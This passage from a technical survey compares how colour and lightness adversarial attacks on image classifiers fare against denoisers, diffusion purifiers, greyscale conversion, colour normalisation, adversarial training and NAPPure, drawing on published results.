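Much of the rise in the error rate on NCF images comes from mistakes that the defences themselves introduce. JPEG raised the error rate by 6.0 points on unaltered photographs and by 4.9 points on NCF images. ComDefend raised it by 16.8 and 15.8 points respectively. Only NRP raised it more on NCF images (8.5 points) than on unaltered photographs (5.4 points).

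A different calculation leaves more room for a real strengthening. It takes only the photographs that a system, with its defence in place, gets right before the attack, and asks how many of them the attack turns into errors. If the photographs that were wrong to begin with stay wrong, the share for NCF is

$$\frac{57.7-11.4}{100-11.4}=52\%$$

without a defence, 55 percent with JPEG, 59 percent with NRP and 63 percent with ComDefend. ColorFool's share more than doubles behind ComDefend, from 23 to 52 percent, which the defence's ordinary errors cannot explain.

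Yuan and colleagues looked at cleaned versions of an attacked photograph of a great egret, a white wading bird. All three defences left the altered colours in place. JPEG and NRP also suppressed details such as the feathers, and ComDefend added repeating patterns. The researchers suggest that this damage made the classifier less confident of the right class, making it easier for the colour change to cause a misclassification. This explanation is plausible, but a single image is weak evidence for it.

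An attack's success rate against these defences largely follows how well it transferred without them. The six attacks rank in exactly the same order against JPEG compression as against undefended VGG-19, and in nearly the same order against NRP. So an attack that succeeds more often than another against JPEG does not necessarily survive compression better.

R&P and HGD seem far more effective, misclassifying 26.0 and 23.5 percent of NCF images, but they also use much stronger classifiers than VGG-19. Yuan and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet, apparently the network R&P uses, without any added defence. It misclassified 26.9 percent of NCF images and 4.2 percent of unaltered ones, so random resizing and padding seem to have added almost no protection against NCF. The table has no result for HGD's classifier by itself.

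NCF's success rate averaged 48.1 percent across these five defences and six others, including greyscale conversion and adversarially trained networks. The same systems had an average error rate of 16.3 percent on unaltered photographs, so errors that occur without an attack account for about a third of NCF's success rate.

The results from Yuan and colleagues are good evidence that denoisers do little against colour changes. However, this comparison included no norm-bounded attack, so it does not show that adversarial noise would have succeeded less often against the same defences.

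### Diffusion purification

An appendix of *NatADiff* compares how well several attacks work against the diffusion purifier DiffPure. The attacks include projected gradient descent, AutoAttack (a standard test made up of bounded attacks), NCF and ACA. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues introduced ACA in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (2023). It alters a photograph's content as well as its colours, so it is not a pure colour attack.

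All the images were made against ResNet-50. The table gives the error rate for that network and the average for eight others, including two adversarially trained networks and four vision transformers, all in percent.

| Images | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with DiffPure | Eight others | Eight others with DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 99.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoAttack | 100.0 | 23.5 | 8.2 | 23.6 |
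| NCF | 74.8 | 68.8 | 30.0 | 56.9 |
| ACA | 78.8 | 60.8 | 49.6 | 56.8 |

On ResNet-50, purification reduced the success rate of projected gradient descent by 77.5 points and that of NCF by only 6. Both attacks had full access to that network and were tested against the same purifier, so this is the most direct evidence that a colour change survives denoising better than bounded noise does.

Strangely, purification nearly doubled NCF's success against the other eight networks. All eight made more errors on purified NCF images than on unpurified ones. For ViT-H, the largest network in the test, the error rate rose from 17.2 to 46.1 percent. The paper reports NCF's success rate as an average over all nine networks, which rose from 35.0 to 58.2 percent.

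DiffPure's own errors account for part of this. The comparison has no figures for purified clean photographs, but the images from projected gradient descent are a reasonable substitute because they were nearly harmless to the eight other networks. Before purification, those networks had an error rate of 7.3 percent on these images, compared with 5.7 percent on clean photographs. Purification raised the rate to 22.4 percent, and most of that increase must come from damage to the pictures.

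Purification turned about 16 percent of the correct answers on ordinary photographs into wrong ones. If it had done the same to photographs recoloured by NCF, their error rate would have risen from 30 to about 41 percent, but it rose to 57 percent. Purification therefore seems to do more harm to recoloured photographs than to ordinary ones.

*NatADiff*'s tentative explanation is that NCF's colours may push an image into a region that is improbable under the diffusion model once the noise is added. The model is then less likely to recover the original when it removes the noise, so the classifier receives a poor reconstruction.

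Yuan and colleagues' account of JPEG suggests that unusual colours may instead lower a classifier's confidence in the right answer, so that an ordinary loss of detail is enough to make it choose a wrong one. If the first explanation is right, DiffPure should distort shapes and textures more in a recoloured photograph than in the original. If the second is right, it should damage both equally, and only the classifier's response should differ. A researcher could check this by recolouring photographs at random, purifying both versions and comparing their lightness channels.

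NCF uses a gradient search to fit its colours to the network it attacks. Purification may disturb that fit while leaving the borrowed colours in place, which is a more likely cause of the small drop on ResNet-50.

After purification, ACA's images fooled the other networks just as often as NCF's, although ACA does not work mainly through colour. This suggests that colour alone does not explain why such attacks survive purification. Any large change that is part of a picture's content may be hard for a purifier to undo.

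These figures also depend on how much noise the purifier adds. All three experiments used image classifiers, so they do not cover models that answer questions about pictures, which the later relighting attacks targeted.

### The missing test for lightness

Huang and colleagues say that one reason to attack lightness is that bounded noise is weak against denoising. But neither the first nor the final version of their paper includes a test of a denoiser on ALA's images. They measured success on the attacked network, transfer to undefended networks and image quality.

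The work cited for the claim also studies a different kind of denoising. It adds steps to a network that denoise the network's internal features, and trains that network on adversarial examples. Its success against bounded noise is weak evidence of how well a filter works when it cleans the image before it reaches an ordinary classifier.

The other experiments do not isolate the effect of lightness, because ColorFool keeps lightness fixed and NCF changes lightness and colour together.

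Based on the arithmetic of filters, the broad part of ALA's change would probably survive denoising, but the classifier might still label the image correctly. ALA's target lead for the wrong class is only 0.2 in the logits, whereas Huang and colleagues set it to 20 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. If a filter blurs a few useful details, the right class could regain first place even though every lightness change is still visible. ALA's curves can also amplify fine grain, which a denoiser would partly remove. This would be easy to test by running existing adversarial images and clean photographs through JPEG compression, a median filter and a purifier.

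### What a fair comparison would hold equal

The first thing to equalise is the set of photographs. A test should use only those that the classifier gets right both before and after denoising, so that it does not count the denoiser's mistakes as successes for the attack. For a photograph $x$ with label $y$, its altered version $x'$, a classifier $F$ and a denoiser $D$, let $A$ be the set of photographs for which

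$$F(x)=y,\qquad F(D(x))=y,\qquad F(x')\neq y$$

The attack's survival rate is the share of $A$ for which $F(D(x'))$ is still wrong. If 840 of 1,000 photographs meet the first two conditions, the attack fools the classifier on 700 of them, and 630 of those are still misclassified after denoising, the survival rate is 90 percent. Unlike a plain error rate, this number does not rise just because the attack was strong before denoising. The published averages are not enough to calculate it, because it requires the result for each image.

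The attacks also need to be equally strong before the defence is applied. One way to ensure this is to continue each attack until the wrong class leads by the same margin. Otherwise, the result can depend on which noise attack is chosen for comparison. *NatADiff* also tested a simpler defence that averages the classifier's answers over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of the image. On ResNet-50, it lowered the success of one noise attack, projected gradient descent, from 99.4 to 14.5 percent, but that of another, AutoAttack, only from 100 to 79.4 percent. NCF's success fell from 74.8 to 60.2 percent, which looks very robust compared with projected gradient descent but ordinary compared with AutoAttack.

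The size of the changes is harder to match. If both attacks had the same pixel norm, either the colour attack could make only a barely visible tint or the noise attack could cover the picture in grain. Matching how often people notice the changes would make more sense, using a test like the one in *SCOOTER*. None of the three experiments did this.

The effect of smoothness should also be separated from the effect of the change's size. A researcher could shuffle an attack's per-pixel colour changes around the image, which would keep the norm the same but add much more fine detail. Among images that fooled the classifier in both forms, if a denoiser restored the right answer more often for the shuffled version, the difference would be due to smoothness.

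For a fair comparison, both attackers should know the same amount about the defence. Neither attacker planned for it in these experiments, but bounded attacks do much better against JPEG and other denoisers when the attacker can plan for the denoising.

Colour attackers could adapt too, and ColorFool would need almost no changes. Its search needs only predicted labels, so an attacker could place the filter in front of the classifier and run the same random trials on the two together. A diffusion purifier would complicate this, because its random noise can change the predicted label from one run to the next. The attacker would have to try each colour change several times, since an attack that stops at the first wrong label might have succeeded only by chance. A fair test would let both attackers adapt to the defence, with the same number of queries or gradient steps.

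## Defences against colour and lightness changes

Denoisers leave most of a colour or lightness change intact because it resembles ordinary variation between photographs. A defender can instead discard the property the attacker altered, train the classifier to tolerate the change, or estimate the change and reverse it. These are all harder than removing fine noise, because classifiers also use colour and shading to recognise things.

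### Converting to greyscale

If an attacker changes only a and b, the colour channels of Lab, the lightness channel L stays the same. A classifier that takes only L as input should give the same answer before and after the attack, however large the change. Discarding the colour channels does not help against an attack that changes only L.

Yuan and colleagues tested converting images to greyscale before VGG-19 classified them, using images made to fool Inception v3. One column of the table gives the error rate after conversion, in percent. The other columns show how many percentage points higher the error rate was for each attack than for unaltered photographs, without and with conversion.

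| Images | Error rate in greyscale | Points added, colour | Points added, greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 26.7 | – | – |
| Hue and saturation shift | 33.6 | 34.4 | 6.9 |
| ReColorAdv | 34.4 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| cAdv | 27.8 | 12.0 | 1.1 |
| ColorFool | 31.1 | 20.4 | 4.4 |
| ACE | 30.8 | 12.7 | 4.1 |
| NCF | 37.9 | 46.3 | 11.2 |

cAdv changes only a and b, and greyscale conversion removed nearly all of its effect. ColorFool also leaves L alone, yet about a fifth of its effect remained. One likely reason is that the usual conversion does not compute L. It adds 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. A grey sky of lightness 75, about (185, 185, 185), stays at 185. A turquoise sky of the same lightness, (76, 204, 183), becomes 163, so a change of colour alone has darkened the grey picture by 22 levels.

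Clipping is another possible reason. Lowering the b value of a mid-grey by 100 produces a blue too vivid for RGB, and clipping it to the nearest permitted values raises its lightness from 50 to about 56. Keeping L instead of the usual grey value would avoid the first problem but not this one.

ReColorAdv's map changes lightness as well as colour, and nine tenths of its fairly small effect survived. NCF also changes lightness but lost three quarters of its effect, so most of the damage it did to VGG-19 probably came from colour. The hue and saturation shift keeps only the value channel of HSV fixed, so it can still change the grey picture a lot. Pure yellow and pure blue have the same HSV value, but the usual conversion turns yellow into a grey of 226 and blue into a grey of 29.

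Converting images to grey raised VGG-19's error rate on unaltered photographs from 11.4 to 26.7 percent. The network also made more mistakes on ReColorAdv, cAdv and ACE images with this defence than without it. VGG-19 had learned from colour photographs, so a network trained on grey ones would probably lose less accuracy.

The attackers in this test did not know about the conversion. One who did could switch to a lightness attack such as ALA.

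### White balance and histogram equalisation

Normalising a photograph's colours discards less than greyscale conversion does. A simple form of white balance assumes that the average colour of every scene is grey. It scales each channel so that all three have the same mean:

$$\hat x_c=\frac{m}{m_c}\,x_c,\qquad m=\frac{m_R+m_G+m_B}{3}$$

Here $m_c$ is the mean of channel $c$. If an attacker multiplies the red channel by 1.2, its mean rises by the same factor and the division cancels the change, leaving at most a slight difference in overall brightness. But the method also changes the colours of photographs that nobody attacked. A photograph of a lawn with an average colour of (64, 160, 40) comes out with an average of (88, 88, 88), so the grass turns grey.

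Subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation goes further and undoes any change from $v$ to $av+b$ with positive $a$. NCF mixes the channels, so a defender would have to normalise them together. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the photograph's mean colour and covariance matrix, the normalised colour is $z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$. After NCF has applied its matrix $T$, the same procedure gives

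$$z'=Qz,\qquad Q=(T\Sigma T^\top)^{-1/2}\,T\,\Sigma^{1/2},\qquad QQ^\top=I$$

Apart from the effects of clipping, normalisation therefore removes everything NCF did except a rotation (or, in principle, a reflection) of the colour axes. There is no rotation when NCF's original transport matrix stretches colours along the axes on which they already vary. Otherwise some colours stay wrong, though three numbers are enough to describe the rotation.

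Histogram equalisation suits lightness curves better. It replaces each lightness with the share of the picture's $n$ pixels that are no lighter:

$$E_x(v)=\frac{\#\{p: x_p\le v\}}{n}$$

If an attack changes pixel values with a strictly rising curve $\varphi$, the pixels keep their order. Equalisation therefore gives each pixel the same value as before, so $E_{\varphi(x)}(\varphi(v))=E_x(v)$, where $E_x(v)$ is the equalised value of $v$ in image $x$. The equalised picture is the same with or without the attack, apart from rounding and clipping. A version of ALA restricted to rising curves fooled ResNet-50 on about 74 percent of images, and equalising L should undo nearly all of that effect.

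Equalisation does not undo the full version of ALA, because ALA's curves can decrease, which puts some tones in the wrong order, and equalisation keeps that order. ACE's three curves never decrease, so equalising red, green and blue separately would remove its change except where a flat segment has merged several tones into one.

Equalisation can also make fine noise much stronger. Suppose a pale sky fills 60 percent of a photograph and its lightness varies by only 10 levels out of 255. Equalisation spreads the sky over about 153 levels, making its grain and any adversarial noise in it about 15 times stronger. A classifier would have to learn from equalised photographs to cope with this, and it could no longer use overall brightness to tell a night scene from a snowfield.

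### Training on pixel noise

Adversarial training changes the classifier and leaves the photograph as it is. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested whether training against noise also protects against colour changes. They used a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 in three ways: normally, with a prototype loss, and with that loss plus adversarial training on images from the basic iterative method. The prototype loss keeps the network's internal features for each class close together and far from those of other classes. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

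| Attack | Normal training | Prototype loss | Prototype loss and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 96.9 | 56.0 | 50.0 |
| Translation-invariant version | 96.3 | 61.9 | 57.7 |
| DeepFool | 85.5 | 78.4 | 66.5 |
| SparseFool | 99.4 | 80.1 | 69.1 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 86.7 | 89.6 | 96.6 |
| ColorFool | 99.4 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

ColorFool succeeded almost every time, and the hue and saturation shift succeeded more often against the defended networks than against the ordinary one. These results are weaker evidence about adversarial training than they may seem, because the prototype loss provided most of the protection against the basic iterative method, and adversarial training lowered that attack's success rate by only another six points.

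The colour attacks were also less restricted. ColorFool tries random colour shifts of growing size on the defended network until one fools it, while the basic iterative method must keep its changes within a small bound. A fairer test would limit how far ColorFool may shift the colours. When Laidlaw and Feizi attacked noise-trained networks with ReColorAdv, which has such a limit, the networks kept over half their accuracy.

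Yuan and colleagues' results on ImageNet-style photographs show the same contrast. The next table compares an undefended ResNet-50 with two adversarially trained networks, a ResNet-152 and a ResNeXt that also denoises its internal features. It gives the percentage of correctly classified photographs that each attack caused the network to misclassify. These percentages are calculated from the published error rates and assume that photographs misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified.

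| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50 | Trained ResNet-152 | Trained ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 31 | 37 | 38 |
| ReColorAdv | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| cAdv | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| ColorFool | 19 | 40 | 33 |
| ACE | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| NCF | 43 | 45 | 50 |

Only ReColorAdv did worse against the trained networks, and ColorFool did about twice as well. Yuan and colleagues suggest that feature denoising fails because colour attacks add little high-frequency noise. This would explain why the defence doesn't help, but not why a network might become more vulnerable. Training against fine noise may lead a network to ignore fine detail and depend more on broad colour. Alternatively, the trained networks, which misclassified 20 to 29 percent of unaltered photographs, may have classified many of the others correctly by only a small margin. The networks also differ in architecture, so the comparison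 cannot show which explanation is right.

### Training on colour and lightness changes

A defender can train on the colour changes themselves. Chen, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, attacked classifiers with a linear change of colour and then retrained the classifiers on the results. Their attack gives every pixel $p$ the colour

$$p'=Ap+rb$$

where $A$ is a 3×3 matrix, $b$ holds three offsets, and $r$ is the range of pixel values. Brightening leaves $A$ as the identity matrix and makes all three offsets equal, while a change of contrast multiplies the identity by a number. To get images for retraining quickly, they adjust the twelve numbers by gradient steps. After each step, they move the numbers back if they are too far from the identity, or if the picture's structural similarity to the original is too low.

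The attack can also sort the pixels into groups of similar colour and give each group its own colour map of twelve numbers. With one group, it applies a single map to the whole image, and with as many groups as pixels, it can make any change, including ordinary adversarial noise. Intermediate numbers of groups give attacks between these two, and a defender could in principle train on images made with many different numbers of groups.

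Chen and colleagues tested these attacks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a collection of photographed house numbers, and found them significantly harder to defend against by retraining than Carlini and Wagner's. They also combined colour changes with geometric ones, such as rotation, and concluded that training a network to resist several kinds of attack at once is harder still. They describe pixel noise as a narrow, dense set of changes around the photograph and colour transformations as a broad, sparse one. This may help explain why retraining works less well against colour changes, since training images can cover only a small part of a broad set.

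In Laidlaw and Feizi's results, a network trained on ReColorAdv, noise and spatial changes together was slightly better against noise but much worse against ReColorAdv than one trained on ReColorAdv alone.

For lightness, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 12,000 images, half altered by ALA and half original ImageNet photographs. They then tested it on lightness-corrupted images from ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with common kinds of damage. Accuracy rose from 58.93 to 62.01 percent, so the model made about 7.5 percent fewer mistakes.

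They present this as data augmentation for unfamiliar lighting and do not report how well the fine-tuned network resists ALA. The test corruptions are not chosen to mislead the network, but an attacker could run ALA again on the fine-tuned network and look for a curve that still works. Adversarial training normally prepares a network for such repeated attacks by making new adversarial images as the network changes, but here the altered images were a fixed set.

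The experiment also lacks a control. Training on photographs with random lightness curves, or further training on the original photographs alone, might have produced some or all of the three-point gain. Comparing a model trained on ALA images with one trained on randomly adjusted images would show whether searching for harmful curves helps more than ordinary augmentation.

### A purifier tested on unrestricted images

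*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* describes a defence against both bounded noise and unrestricted attacks. The defence blurs the image, then restores detail with a diffusion model trained to sharpen low-quality pictures (super-resolution). It is "gradient-free" because it computes no gradients while cleaning an image, which cuts the time per ImageNet picture to 1.1 seconds, compared with 13.3 for DiffPure.

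The blur replaces each pixel with the average of the other 14 pixels in a 3×5 window. This reduces a checkerboard pattern to a seventh of its strength and reverses its sign, but, like any averaging, it leaves a uniform brightening unchanged. The super-resolution model uses the blurred image as its guide, so it is unlikely to change the overall colour.

The tests used two unrestricted attacks, neither of which is a colour or lightness attack. AdvDiff generates a whole picture with a diffusion model while steering it towards a wrong class. DiffAttack alters a photograph with a diffusion model, and is different from Kang and colleagues' attack on purifiers, which has the same name. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-50 classifying each purifier's output.

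| Attack on ImageNet | DiffPure | Blur and super-resolution |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, bound of 8/255 | 43.9 | 67.6 |
| DiffAttack | 59.2 | 65.5 |
| AdvDiff | 24.8 | 42.2 |

Training the super-resolution model further on blurred images, including adversarial ones, raised the last figure to 43.1 percent. The purifier still failed on most AdvDiff images, and the paper lists unrestricted examples among the defence's limitations. It also recommends using the cleaned images mainly to detect attacks, because the images can be of low quality.

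The defence relies on adversarial images being close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change of pixels can restore the right answer. A strong recolouring may put an image well inside the wrong class. The blur provided much of the protection against AutoAttack, giving 55.9 percent accuracy alone, compared with 41.2 percent for super-resolution alone. However, a blur has no effect on a broad tint.

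The tests probably overstate how well the defence resists attackers who know how it works, even when the attack is bounded noise. The program's blurring step blocks gradients, so the simulated attackers used gradients only from the diffusion part. But the blur is a fixed average whose gradient is easy to derive, and an attacker who included it might do considerably better.

### NAPPure: estimating the change

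To reverse a change, a purifier needs a description of what the attacker may have done. NAPPure, by Nan and colleagues, assumes that the defender knows the type of change $f$, such as a blur, but not its settings $\varepsilon$, such as the shape of the blur. It searches for the clean image $x$ and the settings together:

$$\min_{x,\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E\,\|D(x+\sigma n)-x\|_2^2+\lambda_1\phi(\varepsilon)+\lambda_2\|x_{\mathrm{adv}}-f(x,\varepsilon)\|_2^2$$

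For the first term, the method adds random noise $\sigma n$ to the candidate image and removes it with a diffusion model's denoiser $D$. This barely changes an image typical of the training data, so the term is small for such images. The second term penalises large changes, and $\phi$ is lowest for settings that leave the image unchanged. The last term requires that applying the estimated change to the estimated clean image reproduce the input image.

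The search starts with $x$ set to the incoming picture and with settings that change nothing. It then updates $x$ and the settings in turn, 500 times, and passes the final $x$ to the classifier.

Nan and colleagues built versions for three non-additive changes. For blur, $\varepsilon$ is the grid of weights in the blurring filter. For an object covering part of the picture, $\varepsilon$ is the object's pattern, position and size. Position and size have no usable gradient, so a trained network replaces $f$. For distortion, $\varepsilon$ is how far each pixel has moved.

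The main test used 512 images from GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs in 43 classes. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent. The joint version of NAPPure chains the three changes and added noise, and learns how much of each to apply without being given the type of change in advance.

| Defence | Blur | Patch | Distortion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 13.7 | 1.6 | 24.2 |
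| Adversarial training on the same change | 61.7 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 33.8 |
| DiffPure | 61.5 | 46.3 | 21.9 | 43.2 |
| NAPPure | 86.9 | 74.2 | 51.4 | 70.8 |
| NAPPure, joint version | 76.2 | 57.2 | 37.4 | 56.9 |

Without knowledge of the type of change, the average fell by about 14 points but stayed well above DiffPure's. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where NAPPure averaged 63.8 percent, the joint version 54.1 and DiffPure 50.7. Nan and colleagues say this is because classifiers recognise traffic signs by their clear outlines, which blur and distortion damage.

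The method depends heavily on the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. In a test on distorted signs with $\lambda_2=5$, accuracy was 57 percent at $\lambda_1=0.01$ but 6 percent at $\lambda_1=1$, where the penalty kept the search from undoing the distortion. The researchers chose the weights by trying them on adversarial images of the expected kind, so a defender who misjudged the attack's strength could choose poor weights.

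### What a colour version would need

NAPPure has no colour or lightness version, but its framework needs only a function $f$ that changes the image, a setting of $f$ that leaves the image unchanged, and a penalty. For ALA, $f$ would apply a curve to the L channel, and equal slopes would leave the image unchanged. The penalty could measure how unequal the slopes are after dividing them by their average. For NCF, $f$ would apply a 3×3 matrix and three offsets, starting from the identity matrix and zero offsets.

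These functions have usable gradients and few settings. ALA has 64 settings and NCF has 12, while the distortion version of NAPPure estimates 2,048 for a 32×32-pixel image. ColorFool would be harder to reverse, because the purifier would also have to work out which regions the attacker used.

The larger problem is that many pairs of clean image and colour change explain the same picture equally well. If $f$ can be reversed, the purifier can pick any settings $\varepsilon$ and calculate an image that reproduces the input exactly. The last term of the objective is then zero for every choice, and what remains is

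$$\max_{\varepsilon}\ \log p\big(f^{-1}(x_{\mathrm{adv}},\varepsilon)\big)-\lambda_1\phi(\varepsilon)$$

The purifier has to find the most ordinary-looking picture that requires the least change to the input. This works for blur, because a blurred photograph looks less ordinary than a sharp one, but not for a recolouring that looks as natural as the original.

A small calculation shows how little the average brightness of a picture reveals. Suppose the averages of ordinary photographs vary around 120 with a standard deviation of 30 levels, and an attacker's shifts vary around zero with a standard deviation of 20. If a picture arrives with average $m$, the best estimate of the shift is

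$$\frac{20^2}{30^2+20^2}\,(m-120)\approx0.31\,(m-120)$$

If the attacker brightens a photograph from 150 to 170, the defender estimates a shift of 15 levels and removes most of the change. But for a dark photograph brightened from 80 to 100, the defender estimates a shift of −6 levels and brightens it further, to 106. Over many pictures, correcting them this way reduces the typical error only from 20 levels to about 17.

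A diffusion model can use more evidence than an average, such as an unlikely tint shared by grass and skin. But NAPPure's first term would give this evidence little influence, because the denoiser keeps most of any colour that extends over a large area. If a 32×32 picture were 50 levels too bright, the best linear denoiser would darken it by only about 0.2 levels, given the figures above and NAPPure's typical noise of $\sigma=0.5$. A version of NAPPure for colour changes might need a model that evaluates colour directly, such as the colourisation network that cAdv uses.

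Lightness curves that fall over part of their range create a different ambiguity. With slopes of (1, 2, −0.5, 1.5), the original tones 0.475, 0.6 and 0.8 all become 0.7, so no formula can recover a pixel's original tone from its new value alone. The neighbouring pixels may help, because the falling part of the curve leaves dark and light bands on smoothly shaded objects, and a diffusion model could treat these bands as damage. ALA's more extreme curves might therefore be easier to correct than gentle ones that only rise.

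However, a defender only needs a version of the picture that the classifier labels correctly, even if its colours are not the true ones. One option is to have the classifier label several plausible recolourings and take the majority answer. This could defeat an attack that depends on an exact combination of colours. It would do less against NCF, because even random colours from NCF's library cause many errors.
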